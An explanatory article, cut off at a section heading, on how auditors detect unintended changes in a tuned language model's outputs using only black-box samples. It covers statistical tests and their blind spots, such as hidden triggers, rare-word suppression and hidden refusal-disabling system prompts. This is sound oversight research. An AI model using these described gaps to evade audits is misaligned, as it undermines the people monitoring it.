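# Detecting unintended changes in a language model's output after tuning, from its outputs alone

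## What can change in a model's output, and what an outsider can see

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train one on a very large amount of text and then adjust it, often repeatedly, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. These adjustments can also change its wording in unintended ways. The model may start using one word far more often, stop using another, or give nearly the same answer every time where it used to give several. Most people who notice such a change cannot inspect the model and can only send it prompts and read the replies. The methods in this field compare those replies with text from another source and try to infer from the differences how the model has changed.

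### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Meta's Llama 3), and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give it in the usual form, where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting known as temperature:

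P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 51%, 31% and 19%. A lower temperature concentrates the output on the most likely token and a higher one spreads it out, without changing the model. Temperature is part of decoding, the rules that turn next-token probabilities into text. Another of these rules is truncation, which excludes the least likely tokens from the draw.

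A single reply is weak evidence about a model because each reply is drawn at random. The thing to study is the model's output distribution, which is the probability, at given settings, of each possible reply to a prompt. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can write out the full distribution, and every method has to work from samples.

The scores come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Training has stages, and Olmo 3, an open model family, is a convenient example because its makers released a copy of the model after each one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter version through these stages. It begins as a base model, which is trained only to predict text. The main phase of this training used about 6 trillion tokens. A base model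 does not reliably answer questions and may continue a question with more questions, as a web page might.

All tuning after that point is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts and answers. For SFT, the line of Olmo 3 that reasons in writing before it answers used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the model directly on these judgements; this line of Olmo 3 used about 200,000 pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model to predict the judgements, then tune the language model to score highly on it. A last stage of reinforcement learning may reward correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as sums. Refusal training, which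 teaches a model to decline certain requests, can use any of these techniques.

Each of these stages adjusts the weights to make certain whole answers, rather than individual words, more probable. This can also raise the probability of any vocabulary and habits those answers happen to share.

### Suppression, inflation and narrowing

Suppression is a drop in how often a word, phrase or topic appears where it would fit. For example, a model might mention tuberculosis in 12 of every 100 answers about a persistent cough, then in none after a round of tuning for medical caution, although its advice is otherwise sound.

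Inflation is a rise in how often a word or phrase appears, beyond what the prompts call for. A model that described one café in fifty as "tucked away" before tuning might describe half of them that way afterwards.

Narrowing means that repeated answers to the same prompt differ less from one another than they did before tuning. For example, when asked a hundred times to name a ginger cat, the old version gave forty different names, while the new one answers "Marmalade" ninety times. The categories overlap, since "Marmalade" has also been inflated and most of the other names suppressed.

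Ordinary benchmarks tend to miss this change because none of these answers contains a mistake. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and it detects a fall in accuracy well. But Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that auditors who run benchmarks typically decode greedily, always taking the most probable token, and so check only whether the top choice has stayed the same. If a word falls from 30% to 5% at some position while another stays the most probable at 50%, the greedy output there is the same, but people who use the model with random sampling will notice the difference.

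Quality and variety can even move in opposite directions. On a creative-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that a model acting as judge preferred the fully tuned versions of Olmo 3 to the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. Over the same stretch of training, sixteen stories written to one prompt went from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories to about 2.6. A quality score alone would have recorded plain progress. (The two are not always at odds. Some lost variety is just the disappearance of wrong answers, and few people would want that back.)

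Adding more benchmarks doesn't help much either, because a fixed evaluation detects only what its designers built it to measure (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026, *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*). For example, someone would have to suspect that the model's use of the phrase "tucked away" had changed before thinking to count it.

### What makes a change unintended

A change is unintended if nobody specified it, or if somebody specified it for one condition and it spread beyond that condition. The café phrase would be an example of the first kind. The developers wanted warmer travel advice, and the phrase was common in the answers that scored well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example of the second kind, in which a reward meant for one optional personality also raised the use of creature words outside it. In *An Auditing Test to Detect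 Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern. They imagine a company that keeps fine-tuning a deployed model for certain tasks and wants early warning of shifts in areas unrelated to the updates.

An outsider can detect a change in a model's outputs, but needs other evidence to call it unintended. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of replies containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a difference that Google had not documented. Google may have wanted more tables, or they may have been a side effect of something else, and the outputs would look the same in either case. Evidence that a change was unintended can come from the developer's published aims, from its admission, or from a change so odd that it is hard to see why anyone would have asked for it.

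### Levels of access

How much an outsider can establish depends on what access the developer gives them. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the returned text. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing, compares this to crash-testing a car. In this analogy, an auditor who also had the model's weights could inspect every component of the car.

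*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes how to estimate next-token probabilities from text alone, by sending the model the same context many times and taking the fraction of draws in which each token comes next. The method is weak for rare tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a thousand, an auditor who draws a thousand continuations still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it, so its absence from the sample is poor evidence that tuning suppressed it.

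A further difficulty is that the text comes from a service that includes more than the model. The provider may put a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) before every question and may filter the answers. Chauvin and colleagues note that three times in 2025, users of the social network X received replies from the chatbot Grok under an altered system prompt. Someone who saw only the replies could easily have attributed the change to new tuning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on how many requests a user may send can leave an evaluator of a public service with too few samples for a statistically significant result.

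With log-probability access, the auditor sees the text and the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to some tokens. One request then yields information that would otherwise take many samples. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If a token drops off that list, the auditor cannot tell whether it became slightly less likely or a thousand times less likely.

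If a model has open weights, which anyone can download, an auditor can run it on their own machines. They can control every decoding setting, leave out the system prompt, read the probability of any token, and draw as many samples as they can pay for. They can also inspect the model's internal activity or train it further. Auditing researchers call this full access "white-box" and partial views, such as log-probabilities, "grey-box".

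Access to a model's weights does not include access to its training records. These records include the datasets, the reward signals and the notes on what the developers changed and when. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) groups such material under "outside-the-box" access, and Charnock and colleagues likewise treat information about a model as a different dimension from access to it. The records are often more useful than the weights for finding the cause of a change. Someone with only the weights can show that a model overuses a phrase, but will struggle to show which of two million training examples caused the overuse.

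Several studies relevant to black-box detection used open models. Karouzos and colleagues had the weights of every model they compared, and Gao and colleagues had them in most of their simulations, but both groups took their measurements from output text alone. The same measurements should therefore work on a closed service, though an outsider would lack the researchers' knowledge of which version was running and their ability to hold everything else constant.

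### The reference sample, and comparing like with like

To detect a change from word counts or measures of variety, an auditor needs a reference sample of outputs to compare with the changed model's. What a difference means depends on which reference sample the auditor chooses.

The most direct way to tell whether an update changed anything is to compare the updated model with an earlier version. Richter and colleagues imagine a regulator who certified one version and can query its successors only through the provider's interface. But providers retire old versions. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping them available so that others can replicate results. If a provider doesn't, the auditor has to rely on saved replies, which cover only the prompts someone sent before the version was retired.

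When another company hosts an open model, the published weights can serve as the reference. Gao and colleagues used Meta's released Llama weights to check whether commercial services were serving the model they advertised. Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows the effect of post-training as a whole, much of which the developers intended. A copy from an intermediate stage can be used to isolate the effect of the later stages, but few developers release such copies.

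Human writing can also serve as a reference. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) used 2,650 stories that people had posted on Reddit in reply to 53 writing prompts, from a collection that predates the wide use of language models. Comparing a model's output with such a sample shows how much it differs from human writing, but not whether the model changed, because its output may have differed just as much before tuning.

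Whatever reference the auditor uses, the two sets of outputs being compared should differ only in the thing under study. Prompts have to be identical, even in details that look trivial. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, an October 2026 study of opinion questions, found that relabeling or reordering the answer options changed the scores of the same tuned models. Length matters because longer answers are more likely to contain any given word. If a word appears on average once per thousand words, about 10% of 100-word answers and about 18% of 200-word answers will contain it, even though the model uses it at the same rate. The system prompt should also be the same for both sets, if the auditor can control it.

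Temperature should match too. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at T = 0.6, which was right for isolating the effect of training. But the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, and its output is less varied at 0.6, so the gap between the models as people actually run them may be wider.

The chat template, the set of markers that a chat service wraps around each message to show who is speaking, is probably the easiest condition to overlook. Tuned models learn to expect it and base models generally do not, so prompting each in its usual way can make their outputs differ because of the template as well as the tuning. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the openings of short stories, ten times each inside the full template and ten times each as a bare instruction, with the same weights and temperature. The average distance in meaning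 between two replies to the same prompt was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

Suppose an auditor compares a base model on bare prompts with a tuned model inside its template, and finds that variety has halved. On these figures, the template could account for the entire difference, in which case the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the tuned model is less varied however it is prompted. The auditor can't subtract a standard correction, because the template's effect depends on the task. When asked to write a sentence from a few given words, the same Llama model was slightly more varied with the template than without it.

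Peeperkorn and colleagues separated the effect of tuning from that of the template by running three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its template. For all five models, the tuned version's output was less varied than the base version's even when both had the plain prompt, and the template usually reduced variety further. Tuning therefore did narrow the output, but comparing only the base model with the templated tuned model would have overstated how much of the narrowing persists without the template. Because base models often fail to write a story on request, the researchers supplied the first 20 tokens of a different human story for each sample, and these openings added some variety of their own.

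With a suitable reference and equal conditions, an auditor can use a statistical test on two sets of replies to determine whether anything has changed, but the test may not show what changed. Finding that out takes counts of words, measures of variety, or a search for differences that nobody had thought of. An outsider with only text is at the greatest disadvantage in attribution, which means establishing which training step, dataset, reward, prompt or decoding setting caused the change.

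## Statistical tests of whether the output has changed at all

Two sets of replies from the same model will differ because each reply is a random draw. If an auditor collects two hundred replies on Monday and two hundred on Tuesday, some words will be more common in Tuesday's set even if nobody has changed the model. A two-sample test compares the difference between two sets with the differences that chance alone would produce.

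The null hypothesis is that both sets of outputs came from the same distribution. The auditor computes a test statistic, a number that grows as the sets diverge, and then a p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a chosen threshold, usually 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that something has changed. The threshold sets the false-alarm rate, so an auditor who tests an unchanged model every day at 5% should expect about 18 false alarms a year. The power of a test, which is the probability that it detects a real change, depends on the size of the change, the number of samples and the choice of statistic. A test that finds no change is good evidence that the output is unchanged only if its power was high.

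### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues write the two hypotheses as follows, where π(x) is the probability that the auditor picks prompt x, and P(y | x) and Q(y | x) are the probabilities that the reference model and the model under test, respectively, answer x with y.

H₀: π(x) P(y | x) = π(x) Q(y | x) for every x and y

H₁: π(x) P(y | x) ≠ π(x) Q(y | x) for at least one x and y

Because π(x) appears on both sides, the hypotheses concern only the prompts the auditor might send. If only a model's answers to medical questions have changed, a test that uses prompts about cafés should detect no change.

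Rather than compare P and Q one reply at a time, the test relies on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two replies are. From it the auditor calculates the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

In this formula, p and p′ are two independent replies from the reference model, and q and q′ are two from the model under test. All four are replies to the same prompt, and E means the average. If the models are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The MMD is positive if replies resemble other replies from the same model more than they resemble replies from the other model. With several prompts, the auditor averages the MMD over them.

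The kernel that worked best for Gao and colleagues is the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

The term inside the sum is 1 when the tokens at position i match and 0 when they don't.

Suppose a prompt asks for a two-word description of a café, each word is one token, and the auditor has four replies from each version of a model:

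- Before: "quiet café", "quiet spot", "sunny café", "sunny spot"
- After: "hidden gem", "hidden gem", "hidden gem", "hidden café"

The "before" replies form six pairs. Four pairs share one word and two share none, so the average similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. Among the "after" replies, three pairs share both words and three share one, so the average is 9/6, or 1.5. Of the 16 pairs with one reply from each version, two share a single word ("café") and the rest share none, so the average across versions is 2/16, or 0.125. The estimated MMD is therefore 0.67 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.125, or about 1.92.

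To find out whether 1.92 is large, the auditor can use a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and any other division of the eight replies into two groups of four should give a similar MMD. There are 70 such divisions. The real one gives 1.92, as does the same division with its labels swapped, and none of the other 68 gives more than 1.04. The p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. With realistic sample sizes there are too many divisions to list, so the software shuffles the labels at random many times instead. When reference replies are easy to obtain, the auditor can also draw many pairs of samples from the reference model and compute the MMD for each pair to see how much it varies. Gao and colleagues used this second method for their main simulations because shuffling can reduce the test's power somewhat.

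The MMD computed with the Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can't detect a change only in how tokens are combined. Suppose the old model answers "quiet café" half the time and "sunny spot" the other half, while the new one answers "quiet spot" and "sunny café" equally often. The two models never give the same reply, but each word is as common in its position as before, and the MMD is exactly zero. A kernel that counts only identical replies would detect this change, but fifty-token replies sampled at ordinary temperatures hardly ever repeat, so a small sample may contain no matches.

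To measure power, Gao and colleagues ran the test on pairs of models they knew were different. Each simulation used 25 prompts, which were 100-character excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages. The models continued each excerpt for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The reference model's weights were stored at full 32-bit precision. The altered versions were the same model with either a watermark, which is a slight bias towards certain tokens that lets a provider recognise its own text later, or quantised weights, which are stored in fewer bits to save money. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the median power was 77.4%.

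Power varied widely between models. The table gives the share of tests that reported a change for four of the models. Its last column gives the false-alarm rate, measured by comparing the full-precision model with itself.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
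| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma-2 with 8-bit weights, the Hamming-kernel test reported a change no more often than when there was none. It was also weak against 16-bit weights (fp16), and its power rose only slowly with more samples. Other tests reached full power on the 16-bit versions with enough samples, so the outputs did differ, but the Hamming kernel was poor at detecting the difference.

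Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B Instruct on more Wikipedia text and another on programming exercises, using 1,000 examples each and a very low learning rate. They tested both copies on the Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the data (42 optimisation steps), their test detected the tuning in each copy more than half the time. Power rose sooner for the copy tuned on Wikipedia, but training on code had also measurably changed how the model continued encyclopedia articles. An auditor may therefore be able to detect tuning without knowing the subject of the training data.

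These results assume that the auditor can compare tokens. Many services return only text, so the auditor has to compare characters instead, which lowers the test's power. When comparing characters, the test still distinguished unrelated models every time, but it told closely related Llama models apart only about 75% of the time. Taking five times as many samples made up for the lost power.

### Comparing measured features of the text

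A large MMD doesn't indicate how the two sets of texts differ. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler approach that reduces each text to a few numbers, such as its word count, and compares the distribution of each number in the two sets, which gives some indication of the kind of difference.

The comparison uses the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible value of a feature, the auditor finds the fraction of texts in each set at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions. Suppose five old replies have 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 words, and five new ones have 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Two-fifths of the old replies and none of the new ones have 50 words or fewer, so the gap at 50 is 0.4. No other value gives a bigger gap, so the statistic is 0.4. The test responds to changes in spread and shape as well as in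 the average, so it can detect narrowing in a feature whose average has stayed the same.

Dima and colleagues had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. The text features they measured included word count, the share of long words, sentiment, reading ease, two indices of vocabulary range and several scores from a psychological word list. They also measured perplexity, which is high when another model (here the older and much smaller GPT-2) gives the text a low probability. When they split one model's output in half and compared the perplexities, the test statistic was between 0.008 and 0.015, and the test never detected a difference. Between different models, the statistic ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, with p-values that were effectively zero. Word count, sentiment and the share of long words also separated the models well, but reading ease and the frequency of common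 verbs did not always do so.

Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. With twelve independent features at a 5% threshold each, an unchanged model would fail at least one test about 46% of the time. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.4%. Fisher's method instead combines the p-values, using the statistic −2 Σ ln pᵢ. Three p-values of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12, none of them convincing alone, combine to about 0.03. Fisher's method is valid only if the features are independent, and features of text often aren't. Longer replies, for example, may tend to be more positive. Dima and colleagues describe the three features they combined (word count, sentiment and one of the vocabulary indices) as only "arguably" independent.

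If a provider swaps models while the auditor is still collecting text, the sample will contain text from both models. With 22,000 texts in each sample, the perplexity test could not distinguish a pure sample from one in which 1% of the texts came from the successor model. It could distinguish samples whose proportions of successor texts differed by four or five percentage points. The same limit presumably applies to any change that affects only one reply in a hundred.

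The models in this study differed from one another far more than a round of tuning usually changes a model. The smallest had 350 million parameters and the largest of the older four had 175 billion. The study shows that simple features can separate quite different models, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a subtle update. It also needed thousands of texts per comparison, compared with 250 for Gao and colleagues.

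### Using the reference model's own probabilities

An auditor who has the reference model's weights can compute the probability that model assigns to every token in a text, including text written by another model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make do with one request per prompt.

For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the service and 100 from the reference model. The auditor then runs each reply through the reference model and records each token's rank among the likely next tokens, with rank 1 for the most likely. The reply's score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. For example, a three-token reply with ranks of 1, 1 and 8 scores (0 + 0 + 2.08)/3, or 0.69. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores, and this one separated altered models from originals most reliably.

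The auditor next finds where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If it is higher than 73 of them, its relative rank is 0.73 (ties are broken at random). If the service is running the reference model, its reply is one more draw from that model, and its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the others. Over many prompts, the relative ranks should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the service's model now favours words that the reference model rarely uses, the ranks will bunch near 1. A model that has become more predictable would tend to produce ranks near 0.

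The Cramér-von Mises statistic measures how far n ranks, sorted from smallest to largest, depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

For four prompts, evenly spaced ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the minimum value of 0.02. Ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. The auditor rejects uniformity if uniform ranks would rarely give a value that large.

Zhu and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B on 500 examples, taken either from a set of ordinary instructions or from a set of harmful questions and answers. The test detected the change within the first pass through the data. That pass took only about 16 optimisation steps, but the learning rate was a hundred times higher than the one Gao and colleagues used, so the step counts aren't comparable. Zhu and colleagues also considered a dishonest provider who sends only some requests to the altered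 model, and averaged each test's power over every proportion from none to all. The rank-based test had higher average power than the MMD test throughout the tuning experiments. It also had higher average power for detecting hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's refusals, at 0.86 to 0.90 against 0.75 to 0.82. No test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma-2 or Mistral.

Each method was allowed 100 requests to the service, but the rank-based test also used 10,000 local replies and the reference model's probabilities, while the MMD test used neither. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with the same extra information did worse than the rank-based test in nearly every comparison, probably because it pooled scores from all prompts, so differences between prompts obscured differences between models.

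The two methods also differ in their sensitivity to formatting. One provider's software dropped the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character one place to the left. The MMD test detected a change in every trial, while the rank-based test detected one in 19% of trials. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

The main limitation of the rank-based test is that it needs the reference model's weights. An outsider can use it to check a company that hosts an open model, but not to compare two versions of a closed one.

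### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a test that needs neither weights nor probabilities and reads only one token per reply. It depends on finding prompts to which the model's response is unstable, which they call border inputs. At a border input, the two most likely next tokens have the same score. (There can be more than two, but two is common.)

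When two tokens have almost all the probability, sampling at temperature T picks the more likely one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the difference between their scores. Suppose a small update to the model raises one token's score by 0.01. The table shows the effect when the two tokens were tied, and when the raised token's score was 1 below the other's.

| Temperature | Tied tokens, after the update | Tokens 1 apart, share of the leader before and after |
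|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% / 49.75% | 73.1% → 72.9% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% / 47.5% | 99.995% → 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% / 26.9% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% / 0.005% | 100% → 100% |

An auditor would need more than 300,000 draws to distinguish a token's probability of 50.25% from 50% with reasonable confidence. At a temperature of 0.001, ten draws are enough, because a model that chose each of two tokens about half the time before tuning now gives the same one every time.

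Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For two tokens and a small change d in the difference between their scores, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of a single draw comes to

SNR² = d² × p(1 − p) / T²

where p is the probability of one of the tokens. The number of draws an auditor needs falls in proportion as this quantity rises. At a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 however low the temperature goes, so SNR² grows without limit as T approaches zero, and lowering T from 1 to 0.001 multiplies it by a million. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as T falls, which outweighs the division by T², and SNR² goes to zero. At low temperatures almost all prompts are therefore useless for detecting small changes, while the few at a tie are extremely sensitive. The exception is an update that moves both tied scores by exactly the same amount, which leaves the tie in place.

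Exact ties would almost never occur if computers did not round the scores, and small variations between runs can tip a near-tie either way. To find border inputs, the auditor sends a large number of very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 such prompts per model.

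The auditor then samples each border input repeatedly, and later samples it again. In the simplest version, the auditor reports a change if a token appears in one sample but not the other. With two tied tokens and three later draws, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times with a probability of 1/4, so a single border input would raise a false alarm a quarter of the time. Using several prompts solves this, because the chance that five independent border inputs all produce only one token is 1 in 1,024. The practical version uses five prompts with three draws each, averages the differences between the old and new token frequencies, and reports a change if the average is above a threshold.

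The researchers compared the methods on nine open models of up to 9 billion parameters and many altered copies of each. They made the copies by tuning the model, removing a fraction of its weights, or adding random noise. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Border inputs scored 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The MMD test, run at temperature 0, scored 0.61 for the same money and reached 0.88 at $67 a year, which is the basis for the claim of a thirtyfold saving. Border inputs still scored 0.87 on copies fine-tuned for a single step on a single example. Log-probability tracking, which some of the same researchers had published earlier, performed slightly better, but only some services return the probabilities it requires.

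Tests this sensitive also detect changes that have nothing to do with training. Chauvin and colleagues note that different graphics processors, new software versions and misrouted requests can all alter a service's output. When a test on border inputs rejects the hypothesis of no change, the cause may therefore be a new round of tuning or only new hardware.

### What a rejection leaves open

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that two distributions differ, but not which words changed or whether the change matters. Border inputs are the least informative here because the prompts are arbitrary fragments and each reply is one token. The MMD and rank-based tests use real text but reduce it to a single number. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov approach can show that replies have become longer or more negative in tone, but not that the phrase "hidden gem" caused the change.

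These tests are poorly suited to finding unintended changes after an announced update. The null hypothesis of no change is almost certainly false before the auditor begins, and the tests can detect even 42 steps of tuning on unrelated material, or a single step with border inputs. A rejection therefore adds little to what the auditor already knows. The tests are more useful when the provider claims that nothing has changed, as in Gao and colleagues' audits of hosted Llama models.

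With enough samples, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so a small p-value doesn't indicate a large change. If the share of replies that contain some common word goes from 50% to 51%, comparing 22,000 replies from each model will typically give a p-value of about 0.04. The MMD estimates a distance, which is a better guide to the size of a change than a p-value. But when Gao and colleagues compared this distance with the difference in accuracy on a set of programming problems, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference. Some pairs of models did equally badly on the problems but made quite different mistakes.

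These tests can fail to reject even when tuning has changed something important. For example, a word that appears in one reply in two hundred contributes very little to any of these statistics, so tuning could remove it altogether without a rejection.

### A test that allows for small changes

Richter and colleagues try to deal with trivial differences by changing the null hypothesis. The auditor first chooses a behaviour and a function that scores each reply for it between 0 and 1. For toxicity, they use Perspective API, a service that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. The hypotheses then concern the distributions of these scores for the two models, S and S′:

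H₀: D(S, S′) ≤ ε

H₁: D(S, S′) > ε

D is a distance measure, and ε is a tolerance that the auditor sets. If ε is zero, the test checks for any change in the scores. A larger ε allows some change without an alarm.

The procedure works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two models differ. Each prompt goes to both models, which produce replies with scores b and b′. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier replies to tell the two models' scores apart, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

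(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The auditor rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen false-alarm rate. At a 5% rate, the threshold is 20. The distance D is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) possible for any network φ of the permitted kind.

Suppose φ(b) − φ(b′) were exactly 0.1 for every prompt. With no tolerance, the wealth would grow by 10% each time and reach 20 after 32 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.05, each bet would multiply the wealth by 1.1/1.051, or about 1.046, and it would take 67 prompts to reach 20. With a tolerance of 0.1, the multiplier would be slightly less than 1, and the wealth would shrink with every prompt. The tolerance lowers the multiplier on every bet, so the gambler can overcome it only if the models differ by more than ε.

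If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable on average, and by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor can therefore check the betting test as often as they like and still keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less. With an ordinary test, an auditor who checks the p-value after every batch and stops at the first one below 5% will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. Richter and colleagues also ran each test 24 times on each of three unchanged models. Repeated Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests gave four false alarms, two on each of two models, and the betting test gave one. This difference is too small to prove much, so the case for the betting test rests on the mathematics.

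In the toxicity study, the researchers first set the tolerance to zero and tuned three models to give unsafe answers, saving ten copies of each along the way. For Llama-3 8B, the test detected a change even in the copies closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 samples. They then tuned Llama-3 8B on five groups of tasks that had nothing to do with toxicity, and the average toxicity of its replies rose. The most toxic copy, which was tuned to describe code, identify stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a separate version deliberately tuned to refuse less.

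To choose the tolerance, the researchers measured how far the original model's toxicity scores moved when they changed only the sampling settings, such as temperature and maximum length. With the tolerance set to this distance, 0.0038, the test flagged all five tuned copies in every run. As they raised the tolerance towards each copy's true distance from the original, the test flagged that copy less often, and it almost never did so beyond that point, as the design intends.

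The translation study set its tolerance differently, at the amount of change the researchers could cause by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, this was 0.0072. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, translated much better, with an average score of 0.30 against 0.17 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation), and the test detected a change in nearly every run after 100 samples. Worked examples helped the larger Llama-3 70B so much that its tolerance was 0.0604, about eight times as large. Aya-23-35B scored 0.12 against 0.08 for Llama-3 70B, an improvement of more than half, but the test detected no change with up to 600 samples.

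So the tolerance separates small changes from large ones, but the auditor still has to decide which changes matter by choosing a yardstick. Even a reasonable choice can produce a surprisingly permissive test. The estimated distances can also depend on the amount of data. For some of the tuned models that Richter and colleagues tested, the estimates kept rising as they added data, until they had used the entire set of prompts. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of toxicity, and an auditor should estimate the yardstick with about as many samples as the test will use.

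Like a benchmark, the test only covers behaviours that somebody has thought of in advance and found a way to score. Richter and colleagues note that scoring is still an open problem for some behaviours, such as deception, and that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never set off. It can also miss changes in wording. For example, a test that scores toxicity will not detect that a model has started to describe half of all cafés as hidden gems, because this does not affect its toxicity scores.

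## Comparing word counts before and after tuning

An auditor can find out which words a model has started or stopped using by comparing word counts in two bodies of text, or corpora, one from each version of the model. As with the tests above, both versions need the same prompts and settings, and the results cover only words that those prompts are likely to elicit.

A convenient prompt is the first half of a human-written text, which both models are asked to continue. Juzek and Ward (2025) did this with abstracts of medical papers in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. The two continuations then share a subject, and the original second half can serve as a human reference.

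### From counts to a test

Software usually groups the forms of a word under its dictionary form, or lemma, so that "delve" and "delves" count together. It also labels parts of speech, so that "a run" and "to run" count separately. Because the two corpora are rarely the same length, the auditor converts each count to occurrences per million words:

occurrences per million = (count / total words) × 1,000,000

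Suppose each version of a model has written a million words about cafés, and "nestled" appears 20 times before tuning and 100 times after. If tuning had no effect on the word, the 120 occurrences should split about evenly, 60 to each corpus. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = (20 − 60)²/60 + (100 − 60)²/60 = 53.3

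The full calculation also includes the counts of all other words, which add almost nothing here. For an unchanged model, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty and exceeds 53 less than one time in a trillion.

The chi-square test is an approximation that becomes unreliable when the expected counts are below about five. An exact test avoids this problem. If the corpora are the same length and the model has not changed, each occurrence of a word is equally likely to fall in either corpus. For a word that appears five times before tuning and never after, the probability of a split this uneven in either direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. *Modelling Creativity* (2016), a study of the words typical of writing about creativity, used a related statistic called the log-likelihood ratio because it is more accurate for infrequent words, but still excluded words with fewer than five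 occurrences.

### Ranking the words that moved

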